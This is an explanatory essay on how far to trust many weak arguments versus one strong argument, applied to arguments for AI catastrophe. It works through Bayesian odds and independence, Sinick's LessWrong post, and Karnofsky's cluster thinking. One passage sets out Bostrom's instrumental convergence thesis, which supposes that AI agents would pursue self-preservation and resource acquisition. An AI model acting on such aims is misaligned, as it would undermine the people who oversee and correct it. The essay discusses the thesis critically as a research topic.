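# Many weak arguments or one strong argument for AI catastrophe

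## What it means for an argument to be weak, and how arguments combine

People who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, argue for this in two ways. Some set out one explicit chain of premises that ends in catastrophe. Others offer several separate considerations and hold that together they give good reason for worry, though none is decisive alone. Since 2013, writers around the forum LessWrong, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, have disputed which kind of case deserves more trust. Much of the dispute is about the general question of how far to believe a claim that many imperfect arguments support.

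*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published by the research group AI Impacts in 2024, lists ten arguments along with counterarguments. One argument is that AI will come to dominate humans through superior abilities, as humans came to dominate other animals. A counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Another argument is that AI will have very large impacts, which generally raise the chance of large risks. A counterargument is that electricity also has large impacts. A reader who finds all ten arguments doubtful could conclude that together they justify serious worry, or that their failure to convince is a reason for calm. The reader could also pick the best argument, test it hard and ignore the other nine. Choosing sensibly among these responses requires a little probability theory and a clearer idea of what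 "doubtful" means.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false. Odds are easier to use for combining evidence because each new piece of evidence multiplies them by a single number, the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

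*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a patient from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones. A test comes back positive for 90 percent of the sick and 30 percent of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. This triples the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy, with a 3/7 (about 43 percent) probability of being sick.

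A bit of evidence is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles the odds. Ratios multiply, so bits, which are their logarithms to base 2, add. A ratio of 8 is worth 3 bits, a ratio of 3 about 1.6 bits, and a ratio of 1 nothing at all. If the patient takes further tests of the same quality, and each can go wrong only for its own reasons, a run of positive results has this effect:

| Positive results | Odds of sickness | Probability | Belief in bits |
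|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:4 | 20% | −2.0 |
| 1 | 3:4 | 43% | −0.4 |
| 2 | 9:4 | 69% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 27:4 | 87% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 81:4 | 95% | 4.3 |

Each result adds the same 1.6 bits, yet the second raises the probability by 26 percentage points and the fourth by only 8. The number of points an argument moves someone therefore depends on the probability they start from. This problem came up in the LessWrong comments on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One reader proposed rating each argument by the probability of catastrophe it would justify for someone who had seen no other argument. Another wanted to use odds, but suspected that these would also be too hard to assign to such material. A commenter also objected to asking for likelihood ratios, arguing that those for the ten arguments are not conditionally independent.

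### Conditional independence

Two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one doesn't help us predict the other. We can multiply their likelihood ratios, as the table does, only if this condition holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* adds that the outcomes must be independent given both the hypothesis and the background assumptions that connect it to the evidence. If a harmless antibody sets off the patient's test in the same 30 percent of healthy people every time, the assumption that each test errs for its own reasons is false, and the later rows of the table greatly overstate how likely the patient is to have the disease.

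Suppose the odds that a mayor will resign are 1:4, and a newspaper with its own reporter prints the story 80 percent of the time if the mayor is about to resign and 20 percent of the time if not. The story has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it brings the odds to even. If a second newspaper with its own reporter also prints it, the odds rise by another factor of 4, to 4:1, or 80 percent. But suppose both newspapers print whatever the same news agency sends, and the agency is as reliable as one reporter. The first story still brings the odds to even, but the second would then appear whether or not the mayor was leaving, so its likelihood ratio given the first is 1 and the odds stay even.

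Most real cases fall between these two. If the second newspaper checks reports by telephone before copying them, and so drops 10 percent of the true stories and 40 percent of the false ones, its story has a ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, and the final odds are 3:2. When one newspaper partly copies another, its story still adds some evidence, but less than an independent report would.

The stories need to be independent only conditionally, meaning once we know whether the mayor will resign. Before we know that, stories by two honest reporters are linked. With the numbers above, seeing the first raises the chance of the second from 32 to 50 percent, because both reporters are responding to the same fact. We can still count the stories as separate evidence despite this link. We can't if they share a source of error, such as the same wire report or the same mistake, because that would link them even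 after we knew whether the mayor will resign.

People often fail to distinguish several independent sources from one source repeated. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 adults invented articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. Another group read the same set, except that the optimistic articles all cited the same expert. A comparison group read one article on each side. On a scale from 0 to 100, four experts raised confidence by 15 points over the comparison group, and one expert cited four times raised it by 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Poor memory does not explain the result, because readers could generally pick out which experts they had seen. Trust that each journalist had vetted the expert does not seem to explain it either. When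 Yousif and colleagues replaced the journalists with students, who could have verified nothing, the gains were 12 points for four experts and 11 for one.

The effect has limits. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten supporting posts about genetically modified crops. One group saw a new expert in each post, and the other saw the same expert each time. The first few posts raised confidence about equally in both groups. After that, confidence kept rising in the group that saw new experts and levelled off in the other. So people do notice repetition eventually, at least when every post carries the expert's name. A reader of ten arguments about AI has a harder task, because the premises those arguments share aren't labelled.

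### Two meanings of "weak"

An argument can be called weak because it has a doubtful premise, though it would settle the matter if sound, or because it is sound but shifts the odds only a little. People debating AI catastrophe often confuse the two, but they require different probability calculations.

For an argument with a doubtful premise, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, supply the formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

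P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

They had reassuring arguments in mind. Suppose a report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure is only P(X given A), the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may rest on an inadequate theory, a poor model or a miscalculation. If the chance of such a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if there is one is also one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

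The same formula applies to an alarming argument. Suppose an argument has a 20 percent chance of being sound and would make catastrophe 90 percent likely if it were. If it is unsound, everything else one knows puts catastrophe at 5 percent. The total probability is 18 plus 4, or 22 percent. Someone who discards the argument because it is probably unsound ends up at 5 percent, which is much too low. Even a refutation would remove only the support the argument gave, leaving the other reasons behind the 5 percent estimate. Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, because both arguments would have to be flawed at once.

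Philosophers of religion have worked for decades with arguments that shift the odds only slightly. The blog post *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism* (exapologist, 2007) describes Richard Swinburne's distinction between two kinds of good inductive argument. A good C-inductive argument makes a hypothesis more likely than it was before, while a good P-inductive argument makes it more than 50 percent likely. The blogger thinks that no single argument makes God's existence more than 50 percent likely, but grants that the arguments together might. Showing that each argument falls short of proof, or even of 50 percent, therefore does not establish that the combined case fails.

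The patient example shows why it is useful to distinguish the two meanings. The positive blood test left the probability of sickness at 43 percent. Suppose the doctor instead has a tissue slide that shows the disease beyond question, but the laboratory may have mixed up its samples. If the chance that the slide belongs to this patient is 2/7, and a stranger's slide would leave the probability of sickness at the original 20 percent, the probability is again 3/7, or 43 percent. The two pieces of evidence are equally strong for now, but the doctor can call the laboratory to find out whose slide it is, and the probability will then rise to 100 percent or fall back to 20. A call would not change the probability after the blood test, because that test's result is not in doubt and the doctor would need more evidence.

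The ten arguments include both sorts. The comparison with other species is close to the tissue slide. If its premises are true, AI will dominate humans, so the sensible response is to investigate the premises. The argument from large impacts is more like a rather poor blood test, because most people would grant that AI will have large impacts, but that is only slight evidence of catastrophe. The argument from expert opinion is similar. AI Impacts cites median estimates of 0.4 to 5 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment, then asks whether the experts have any demonstrated skill at such forecasts. A reader who doubts all ten arguments therefore doubts the premises of some and, for others, how much the premises support the conclusion.

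The same belief can also be presented as one structured argument or as many separate lines of evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical argument, with premises and a conclusion, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will end in ruin. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that people hold this view because they update on many lines of evidence, not because of a crisp deduction, and that different lines carry the most weight for different people. He still wrote out five premises, to give critics specific claims to dispute.

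### Conjunctive and disjunctive cases

In a conjunctive case every listed step must hold for the outcome to occur. In a disjunctive case any one of several listed paths is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers an example of each from the AI debate: the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats catastrophe from power-seeking AI as the joint result of six conditions, while the researcher Nate Soares lists several conditions, any of which could bring catastrophe about. With made-up numbers, the arithmetic is:

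- Six steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it: 0.8⁶ ≈ 26 percent.
- Six independent paths, each 10 percent likely: 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47 percent.

A conjunction is never more probable than its least probable step, and a disjunction is never less probable than its most probable path, whether or not the steps or paths are independent. Actual disasters tend to mix the two forms, as when either A and B together or C alone would be enough to cause one.

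A case for catastrophe is disjunctive if it describes several paths by which the catastrophe could happen, however many arguments support it. Ten arguments, or reasons to expect the catastrophe, may all concern one path. In a note to its list, AI Impacts warns that its ten arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some describe the same causal pathway using different concepts. A single step in a conjunctive case may also rest on a dozen separate weak considerations.

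### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Arguments for AI catastrophe often rely on two theses, usually as stated in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. This is a claim about which minds are possible. It does not imply that a highly intelligent system will have bad goals, or that engineers could easily give it whatever goal they liked. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom names self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement,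 better technology and acquiring resources. The thesis does not cover all agents or make their particular actions easy to predict. Bensinger points out that an argument for ruin needs the stronger claim that a wide variety of goals favour killing all humans, given the opportunity.

Even together, the two theses leave a gap in the argument for catastrophe. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) use "catastrophe" more broadly, to include globally devastating harm. They observe that both theses assume AI systems have goals of some kind, while the researcher Eric Drexler thinks people can and should build advanced systems without goals. They also report an objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which may not be typical of possible goals in general. If so, both theses could be true but have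 little bearing on the systems people build.

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician and former GiveWell analyst, argued in 2013 that several largely independent weak arguments are a better guide than one relatively strong argument. Critics on LessWrong replied that people can easily find weak arguments for whatever they already believe, and that a few strong arguments are more reliable. On either view, the strength of the ten arguments together depends on how many of them would fail if a shared premise, such as instrumental convergence, were false.

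## The case for many weak arguments

Sinick came to his position while trying to work out whether reducing the risk from AI was a good target for philanthropy. He looked for one relatively strong argument that would settle the question either way. Such an argument depended on answers to further questions, such as what sort of AI people will build by default. Sinick spent a lot of time thinking and talking about this, but his opinion still changed often and by a lot as new evidence came in. The same happened with other important questions that lacked clear-cut evidence. He recognised that this was bad but saw no other way to think about them, and his views did not settle with time as he had hoped.

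He then noticed that new data supported some people's earlier views more often than his own, although they didn't seem to be looking for a strong argument and some of their reasons struck him as too weak to mention. He gradually concluded that they were collecting many weak, largely independent arguments and taking whichever side these favoured overall. In 2013 he recommended this approach in a LessWrong post. He credited some of the thinking behind it to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who later described a related method called cluster thinking.

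The post doesn't record what these people predicted, and someone who reads every new fact as confirmation would also seem to be doing well. Sinick's worked example supports the method better than his impression of his acquaintances does.

### Do quantitative degrees raise earnings?

Sinick's claim was that majoring in a quantitative subject raises people's expected earnings, on average, compared with majoring in something else. He gave six arguments for it and then, to show that each was weak, answered them himself:

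| Argument | Sinick's counterarguments |
|---|---|
| The majors most strongly associated with high pay, such as electrical engineering, computer science and finance, are quantitative. | The students who choose them may have more ability or better-connected families. |
| Outside medicine, law and management, the most visible well-paid jobs are in finance and software, which require quantitative skills. | High-school mathematics may be enough for these jobs, and strict grading may keep graduates out of medical or law school. |
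| Most of the majors with the highest average IQ are quantitative, so the degree signals intelligence to employers. | Students can signal intelligence in other ways, and lower grades send a bad signal. |
| Quantitative subjects measure performance more objectively, so students get more practice in testing their beliefs. | Earnings may depend more on social connections, and a heavy workload leaves less time to make them. |
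| Conventional wisdom says these degrees pay, and strong arguments to the contrary would probably have changed it. | Conventional wisdom is often wrong, and here it probably comes from the correlation between majors and pay. |
| Sinick's clever friends enjoy attacking conventional wisdom, and he had never heard them attack this. | They discuss only a few of the many possible topics, and may want the claim to be true. |

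Sinick writes that eight years earlier he would have decided that nobody could answer most such questions about human affairs. By the time of writing, he thought that the counterarguments were doubtful too. To reject all six arguments, a critic has to suppose that all six counterarguments succeed. Sinick assumed that each has a 50 percent chance of overpowering its argument, independently of the others, so the chance that all six succeed is 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64. He compared the critic's position to Carl Sagan's parable of the dragon in the garage, in which the garage's owner needs a new excuse each time a test fails to find the dragon.

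On these assumptions there is a 98 percent chance that at least one argument survives. This doesn't make the claim 98 percent likely to be true, because a surviving argument may shift the odds only a little. The probability of the claim depends on how many arguments survive and how much each is worth. Suppose the odds start even, and each surviving argument is worth one bit:

| Surviving arguments | Chance of this number | Odds of the claim | Probability of the claim |
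|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1:1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 2:1 | 67% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 4:1 | 80% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 8:1 | 89% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 16:1 | 94% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 32:1 | 97% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 64:1 | 98% |

Weighting each row by its chance gives an overall probability of about 86 percent. If each surviving argument multiplied the odds by only 1.2, the claim would have a 63 percent probability if three survived, although the chance that at least one survived would still be 98 percent.

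Sinick put the claim's probability at about 90 percent, which he considered high enough to act on. He reached that figure by judgement, not from the 1.5 percent. He also admitted that the counterarguments overlap, since the worry about lower grades appears twice. The gap between correlation and causation also appears twice, once for the pay figures and once for conventional wisdom. If the replies in each pair either both succeed or both fail, the six replies amount to four, and the chance that all succeed rises to 1 in 16, or about 6 percent, which is still low. Overlap among the arguments themselves weakens the case more. If conventional wisdom is based only on the pay figures, it adds no evidence.

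For comparison, Sinick wrote out the best single argument he could make from the same material. Many well-paid jobs require some quantitative skill. People who lack it can acquire it through the degree, and people who already have it may need the degree to convince employers. But demanding courses take time and can lower grades, so the value of the degree varies from student to student. Sinick thought a college freshman would find this argument somewhat useful. However, it left out conventional wisdom and the silence of his friends, which did not fit into the chain of reasoning, and it merged the remaining evidence. When new evidence contradicts an argument like this, its user has to rethink all of it, whereas someone with a list can remove or discount one item. Sinick thought this difference was a large part of why his views were unstable.

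Sometimes a large change of mind is correct. A doctor who learns that a tissue slide came from another patient should immediately drop the diagnosis based on it. But Sinick complained that relatively strong arguments outside mathematics and the hard sciences are often much weaker than they look. People who rely on one therefore change their minds too much when they adopt it, and again when they find a flaw in it. This seems to be the best reason for his method, and it applies to AI, where a single argument has to make assumptions about systems that nobody has built.

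### How many arguments, and how to find them

Sinick thought that four to eight independent weak arguments are enough for confidence in a difficult judgement, and that people can keep this many in mind without much trouble. He added that gut feeling can also take in weak evidence that nobody has written down. The arithmetic supports him if the arguments are independent. Starting from even odds, four arguments that each multiply the odds by 1.5 give a probability of 84 percent, and eight give 96 percent.

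Other readers doubted that people could collect such arguments fairly. The commenter Unnamed raised problems including motivated reasoning and hidden dependence between arguments. Sinick accepted that both were real weaknesses and gave an investment bubble as an example of dependence. Another commenter argued that whether someone comes up with a weak argument for a position depends more on whether they believe it than on whether it is true. Sinick responded by proposing to start from the claim, ask what the world would look like if it were true, derive four to eight independent predictions, and check them.

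The advantage of this procedure is that it counts failed predictions. Suppose each prediction has a 75 percent chance of coming true if the claim is true and a 50 percent chance if it is false. A success multiplies the odds of the claim by 75/50, or 1.5, and a failure multiplies them by 25/50, or 0.5. Six successes and two failures raise the claim's probability from 50 to 74 percent. An advocate who listed the six successes as arguments and forgot the failures would get 92 percent.

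This works only if people choose the predictions before they know the results. Someone who already knows that engineers earn a lot takes no risk by predicting it, and several of Sinick's six arguments start from facts he probably knew beforehand. Critics also noticed that he had listed replies to his arguments but no independent arguments against the claim. He said he would expect this if the claim were true, and that none of his readers had offered an argument against it. Many LessWrong readers have quantitative backgrounds, so their silence is poor evidence. For questions with high stakes, he advised asking people who hold the opposite view for their weak arguments. He came to think that using both methods together works better than relying on many weak arguments alone.

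His model for this kind of reasoning was the mathematician Leonhard Euler, who in the 1730s guessed that the sine function factors like a polynomial:

sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Euler had no rigorous proof of his factorisation, but he could check its consequences. Setting x to π/2 gives a product for π that John Wallis had published in the 1650s. Comparing the x² terms on the two sides gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.644934, which matched a value Euler had already calculated numerically. A commenter with experience in mathematics objected that this argument has only a few parts, all fairly strong, and would not convince many people without the idea behind the factorisation. The objection seems right, since agreement to six decimal places is not weak evidence. The example supports checking predictions more than it supports trusting weak arguments.

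Sinick also believed that the best physicists rely mainly on many weak arguments, and cited a friend who works on general relativity. A student replied that physicists do often give several arguments for a claim, but that each is usually strong enough to bet a year of one's career on. Both based their claims only on personal impressions.

### The Penrose example

Sinick's other example is Roger Penrose's view that consciousness involves quantum effects and that no ordinary computer could reproduce it. Sinick considers Penrose one of the greatest physicists of the later twentieth century. He had several relatively strong arguments against the view, and thought that together they easily outweighed the one consideration in its favour, that great physicists are often right. In the past he would simply have concluded that Penrose was wrong, but now he wanted to give the view some probability,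 which he later put at about 0.5 percent, give or take a factor of ten.

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, objected that Penrose is wrong, so the new method had made Sinick more sympathetic to a false belief. He wrote that it would be worrying if Sinick could not easily find cases where the method had led to a new true belief. He added that one could produce many weak arguments against Penrose, and that Sinick seemed not to have looked for them because he already had strong ones. He also doubted that Penrose's standing was strong evidence, because we would be very unlikely to see strong evidence for the theory if it were false. Another commenter said that experts do little better than amateurs outside their own field.

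Sinick replied that he was only hedging, as people do when they wear a seat belt even though they will almost certainly arrive safely. He said that anyone who follows the evidence will sometimes move towards a false conclusion by chance. A third commenter pointed out that we can't judge the move without knowing the probabilities before and after it, since a person who had started at 10⁻¹⁵ would have been wise to go up. This answers Yudkowsky's first point. Someone who gives 0.5 percent to each of two hundred eccentric theories should expect about one of them to be true, so finding that a particular one is false is little evidence against the practice.

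A reader called Vaniver pointed out a more serious problem. Sinick's new respect for independent lines of evidence should have made him more confident that Penrose was wrong, because several independent arguments counted against Penrose and only one weak argument supported him. Vaniver proposed treating Penrose's opinion as 10:1 evidence at first, then cutting this to about 101:100 once Max Tegmark, another physicist, had calculated that the idea did not work. Sinick broadly agreed but distrusted such exact numbers. He also wanted to allow for the possibility that Penrose was right about something but had failed to explain it.

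Sinick then added a correction to his post, saying that the Penrose example came from a different change in his thinking. He used to give weight only to arguments that stood up to scrutiny, but now gave some weight to any argument with a nontrivial chance of being right.

A person could follow this rule and still trust one strong argument above all others. The rule is just the correct way to treat an argument that is probably unsound, and it adds little confidence when every argument is very weak. If ten arguments each have a 0.5 percent chance of being sound, the chance that any of them is sound is at most 5 percent. Readers who give all ten arguments for AI catastrophe such low odds should not ignore them, but they have no reason to be confident of the conclusion. Sinick's earnings example supported a much more confident conclusion because he gave each argument an even chance of surviving.

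### Consilience, cables and hammocks

Sinick called his method the principle of consilience, after what William Whewell named the "Consilience of Inductions", meaning that separate inductions jump together. In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History* (new edition, 1847), Whewell held that a hypothesis gains some support when it predicts more facts of the kind it was designed to explain, and far more when it also explains a different kind of fact without adjustment. Newton's inverse-square law of attraction explained why the planets' periods are related to their distances, and it also explained their elliptical orbits. Universal gravitation, which Newton had inferred from the way the moon and planets disturb one another's motions, also accounted for the slow drift of the equinoxes. In optics, Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes around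 shadows and got nearly the same figure as from the colours of thin plates.

Whewell contrasted these cases with the ancient theory that the planets move in circles upon circles. That theory predicted eclipses correctly, but astronomers had to add circles as they discovered new irregularities. He knew of no case in the history of science in which consilience had supported a hypothesis that later proved false. His claim looks weaker today because general relativity has replaced Newton's account of gravity, although Newton's law remains an excellent approximation.

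Coko, in *Hypothesis and Consilience*, describes the reasoning, also found in other nineteenth-century writers such as John Herschel, as a no-coincidence argument, because a false hypothesis would be unlikely to fit so many different classes of facts by coincidence. Sinick reasoned similarly when he said that six separate counterarguments were unlikely to all succeed. But *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* (2022) shows that Whewell meant something considerably different by the word than later writers do, and Sinick's usage is looser than Whewell's. Newton's theory gave exact results about facts it was not built to explain, while the arguments about degrees only point in the same direction, and each could be mistaken. Even if consilience in Whewell's sense were nearly infallible, we would learn little from that about how often several doubtful arguments are right.

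The American philosopher Charles Peirce, in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), came closer to Sinick's position. He complained that Descartes had replaced the many-sided argumentation of the Middle Ages with a single thread of inference, which often depended on inconspicuous premises. Philosophy should copy the successful sciences, he wrote, and trust the number and variety of its arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. Its reasoning should be like a cable, whose fibres can be very slender if they are "sufficiently numerous and intimately connected", rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable* introduces Peirce's whole theory of inquiry through this and his other metaphors.

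Peirce's second condition seems to conflict with Sinick's condition that the arguments be independent. The two are compatible if the arguments fit together and bear on the same conclusion, while each can go wrong only for its own reasons. For example, Peirce describes someone with a text in cipher who notices that its most common characters occur about as often as e, t, a and s do in English. After substituting those letters, the reader finds that single letters can replace all the other characters so that the whole text makes sense. Any one substitution could fit by accident, but a wrong key would be very unlikely to produce a long passage of sensible English.

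Peirce also knew that such support can be fragile. In the same paper he imagines a cholera patient who recovers after a doctor bleeds him, which is fair evidence that bleeding helps. The evidence loses all its value if we learn that recoveries from cholera are often sudden and that the doctor kept quiet about a hundred other trials he knew of. A list of weak arguments has the same problem if its compiler left out the ones that pointed the other way.

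A LessWrong commenter pointed to a more recent version of the idea in economist Robin Hanson's description of his disagreement with fellow economist Bryan Caplan. By Hanson's account, Caplan pictures knowledge as a long metal chain attached to a solid foundation at one end. Each link mainly introduces error, so people should stay close to the few intuitions they are most confident in. Hanson pictures a large string hammock tied to hundreds of leaves on invisible trees. Nobody can trust any one leaf very far, but the hammock can still hold. Hanson's image doesn't specify how many trees there are, and if all the leaves are on one tree, the hammock comes down when that tree falls.

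### Ten leaky buckets

The best-known objection to combining weak arguments comes from the philosophy of religion. Antony Flew argued in 1966 that a failed proof of God's existence can't add to an accumulation of evidence, since if one leaky bucket will not hold water, there is no reason to think ten will. Alasdair MacIntyre had written in 1959 that three fallacious arguments are no better than one.

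In *The Existence of God*, Swinburne (2004) quotes both passages and replies that it is a mistake to treat arguments that fall short of proof as worthless. Even in strict logic, two premises can together prove a conclusion that neither proves alone. "All students have long hair" does not prove that Smith has long hair, and neither does "Smith is a student", but the two together do. The effect is more obvious with evidence that only raises probabilities. Blood on Smith's hands hardly makes it probable that he murdered Mrs Jones. Neither does his standing to gain from her death, or his being near the scene at the time, but all three together may.

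The effect can be large. Suppose Smith is one of a thousand people who could have done it, so the odds against him are 999 to 1. If the blood multiplies the odds of guilt by 50, and the motive and his presence multiply them by 20 each, no single fact raises the probability of guilt above 5 percent. Together they multiply the odds by 20,000 and raise the probability to 95 percent. This holds only if the three facts are conditionally independent. If Smith is a butcher whose shop is next door to Mrs Jones, the blood and his presence have the same innocent explanation, and the probability is much lower.

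Flew and MacIntyre are right about worthless arguments. A fallacy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so ten of them don't change the odds. Another common reply to Flew is that ten leaky buckets can hold water if stacked inside one another so that the holes don't line up, though stacking doesn't help if every bucket has its hole in the same place.

For each argument, we need to know whether its counterargument removes all of its force or only some. AI Impacts points out that elephants have not obviously dominated beetles. This refutes the claim that a more intelligent species always comes to dominate a less intelligent one, but greater intelligence could still make dominance more likely, so the comparison between AI and humans may still provide some evidence of risk from AI.

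## Cluster thinking and sequence thinking

While Sinick wanted to know how far to believe a claim, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, had to decide where donors' money should go. By 2014 GiveWell was comparing options as different as mosquito nets in Africa, research on risky responses to climate change, and campaigns against factory farming. It rated each option on several criteria and preferred those that did well on many of them. This approach puzzled readers who expected GiveWell to convert everything into one measure of good done. Karnofsky defended it in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014).

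Sequence thinking means making a decision with a single model. The thinker breaks the decision into key questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever the guesses imply. The reasoning has the form "A, and B, and C, therefore X". Cluster thinking means looking at the decision through several models, noting which choice each one supports, and weighing these conclusions against each other. A model can be a detailed calculation or a crude observation, such as that similar plans have turned out badly. Karnofsky regarded both styles as imperfect approximations of ideal reasoning.

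### Two charities compared twice

Karnofsky's example is a choice between Charity A, which vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B, which does basic research to improve the odds that humans will one day colonise space. He gave percentages for the adjustments but used letters for the main quantities, so the other figures here are made up.

A sequence thinker might first estimate that Charity A saves one life per $1,000. The thinker halves the benefit because the costs may be understated and the evidence overstated, then halves it again because the organisation may be less competent than it looks. The final estimate is one life saved per $4,000.

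Charity B spends $1 million a year, which raises the odds of colonisation by one in a billion. Colonisation is worth as much as saving 10²⁰ lives, so the charity saves the equivalent of 100,000 lives per dollar. The thinker cuts this figure by 95 percent because the calculation is speculative, then by 75 percent for doubts about the organisation, by 80 percent because experts seem to prefer Charity A, and by another 95 percent because charities like A have a better track record. These cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but that still leaves 12.5 lives per dollar, 50,000 times as many as Charity A saves.

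A cluster thinker starts from the same facts. The calculation for Charity A gives a good result and is unlikely to be badly wrong, which counts strongly in its favour. Charity B still has the higher estimate after the cuts, but this counts for little because the estimate is so uncertain. Charity A also seems to be the better organisation, experts favour it, and similar charities have done well. The thinker is fairly confident of all three points and chooses Charity A.

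Both thinkers use expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and both consider the experts and the track record. The sequence thinker treats the experts and the track record as reasons to reduce a single estimate, and a large enough estimate will still decide the matter after any reduction. If colonisation were worth 10¹⁵ lives instead of 10²⁰, Charity A would win by a factor of two. The decision therefore depends on the figure the thinker knows least about.

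### Weights, caps and strange conclusions

Cluster thinkers weigh each model by its robustness, which is roughly how likely its conclusion is to survive more information and better models. Neither robustness nor precision guarantees the other. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, a technical supplement by Karnofsky (2014), compares two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a little-known business goes public, which the investor guesses is 60 percent likely and lowers to 50 percent to be cautious. Each bet has an expected value of $50. Suppose, though, that only a third of this investor's past bets have paid off. That record is no reason to doubt the coin's odds, but it suggests the guess about the business is too hopeful. If each bet costs $40, the investor might sensibly take the coin bet and refuse the other.

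The second part of the method, which Karnofsky called sandboxing, caps the influence of uncertain models. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty then gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

This differs from giving the argument a low probability. Suppose robust considerations favour Charity A by 5 points, and one speculative model favours Charity B. Anna thinks the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and multiplies its result by that probability. Ben counts the result in full, up to a limit of 3 points.

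| Model's result in favour of B | Points Anna counts | Points Ben counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 3 |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 3 |

Anna switches to Charity B once the model's result passes 5,000 points. Giving the model a lower probability of being right would only raise this threshold, so a large enough claim will always persuade her. This model alone never makes Ben switch, yet he takes modest claims more seriously than Anna does. If the robust considerations favoured Charity A by only 2 points, a result of 10 would make Ben choose Charity B but barely change Anna's estimate. Karnofsky stressed that cluster thinking does not turn speculative probabilities into very low ones. Ben can apply his cap without deciding how likely the model is to be right.

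Karnofsky called the third part "regression to normality", the idea that the stranger an argument's practical implications are, the more robust its support has to be. One way to apply it is to treat "conventional wisdom is correct and what seems normal is good" as another model and weigh it with the rest. He thought regression to normality often accompanies cluster thinking but is not essential to it. It is also the riskiest part. In a society that accepts slavery, for example, it counts against abolition, and Karnofsky admitted that it can encourage people to conform to very bad beliefs.

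### How this differs from Sinick's method

Karnofsky listed Sinick's post among the ideas that overlapped with his own, and both men distrusted decisions that depend on one chain of reasoning. But Sinick's method is for forming beliefs. Each independent argument multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so a single argument with a ratio of 1,000 would multiply them by 1,000. Karnofsky wrote that he was arguing for better decisions, not correct beliefs, and that a donor can choose the vaccination charity without a settled view of how likely space colonisation is.

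So cluster thinking can limit the weight given to a strong argument about AI, as well as increase the weight given to weak ones. Suppose someone presents a detailed case that work on AI risk is a million times as valuable as any other charitable cause. Sinick's critics might accept the case if they found no flaw in it. A cluster thinker who found no flaw could still limit its weight, and experts' lack of interest might then outweigh it. Karnofsky described himself as someone who might see no problem with an argument but place little weight on it anyway. He advised people who meet this response to make their argument less uncertain, or to show that quite different models lead to the same conclusion.

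The models need to be independent for the same reason that Sinick's arguments do. After the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt raised the point in the comments, Karnofsky agreed that his formal version wrongly assumed independence, and so overstated how much robustness each extra model adds. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at GiveWell, worried about rationalisation. If one of someone's ten arguments is refuted, they can point to the other nine, and critics rarely have the patience to refute several. Beckstead thought that a good cluster thinker should recheck the other nine whenever one fails badly. Karnofsky agreed that this was a real danger, but added that people can also rationalise with a single model, though critics can see its assumptions more easily.

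### Why Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for decisions

One bad estimate can ruin a long calculation. Karnofsky's example was Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future technology will revive them. Hanson listed ten conditions that must all hold for cryonics to be worth paying for, and gave each a probability between 50 and 80 percent. If each condition is 75 percent likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten hold is about 5.6 percent. If one of them instead has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance falls below one in a million, even if the other nine estimates are right. The chance would also be much lower if Hanson missed an eleventh condition that is very unlikely to hold.

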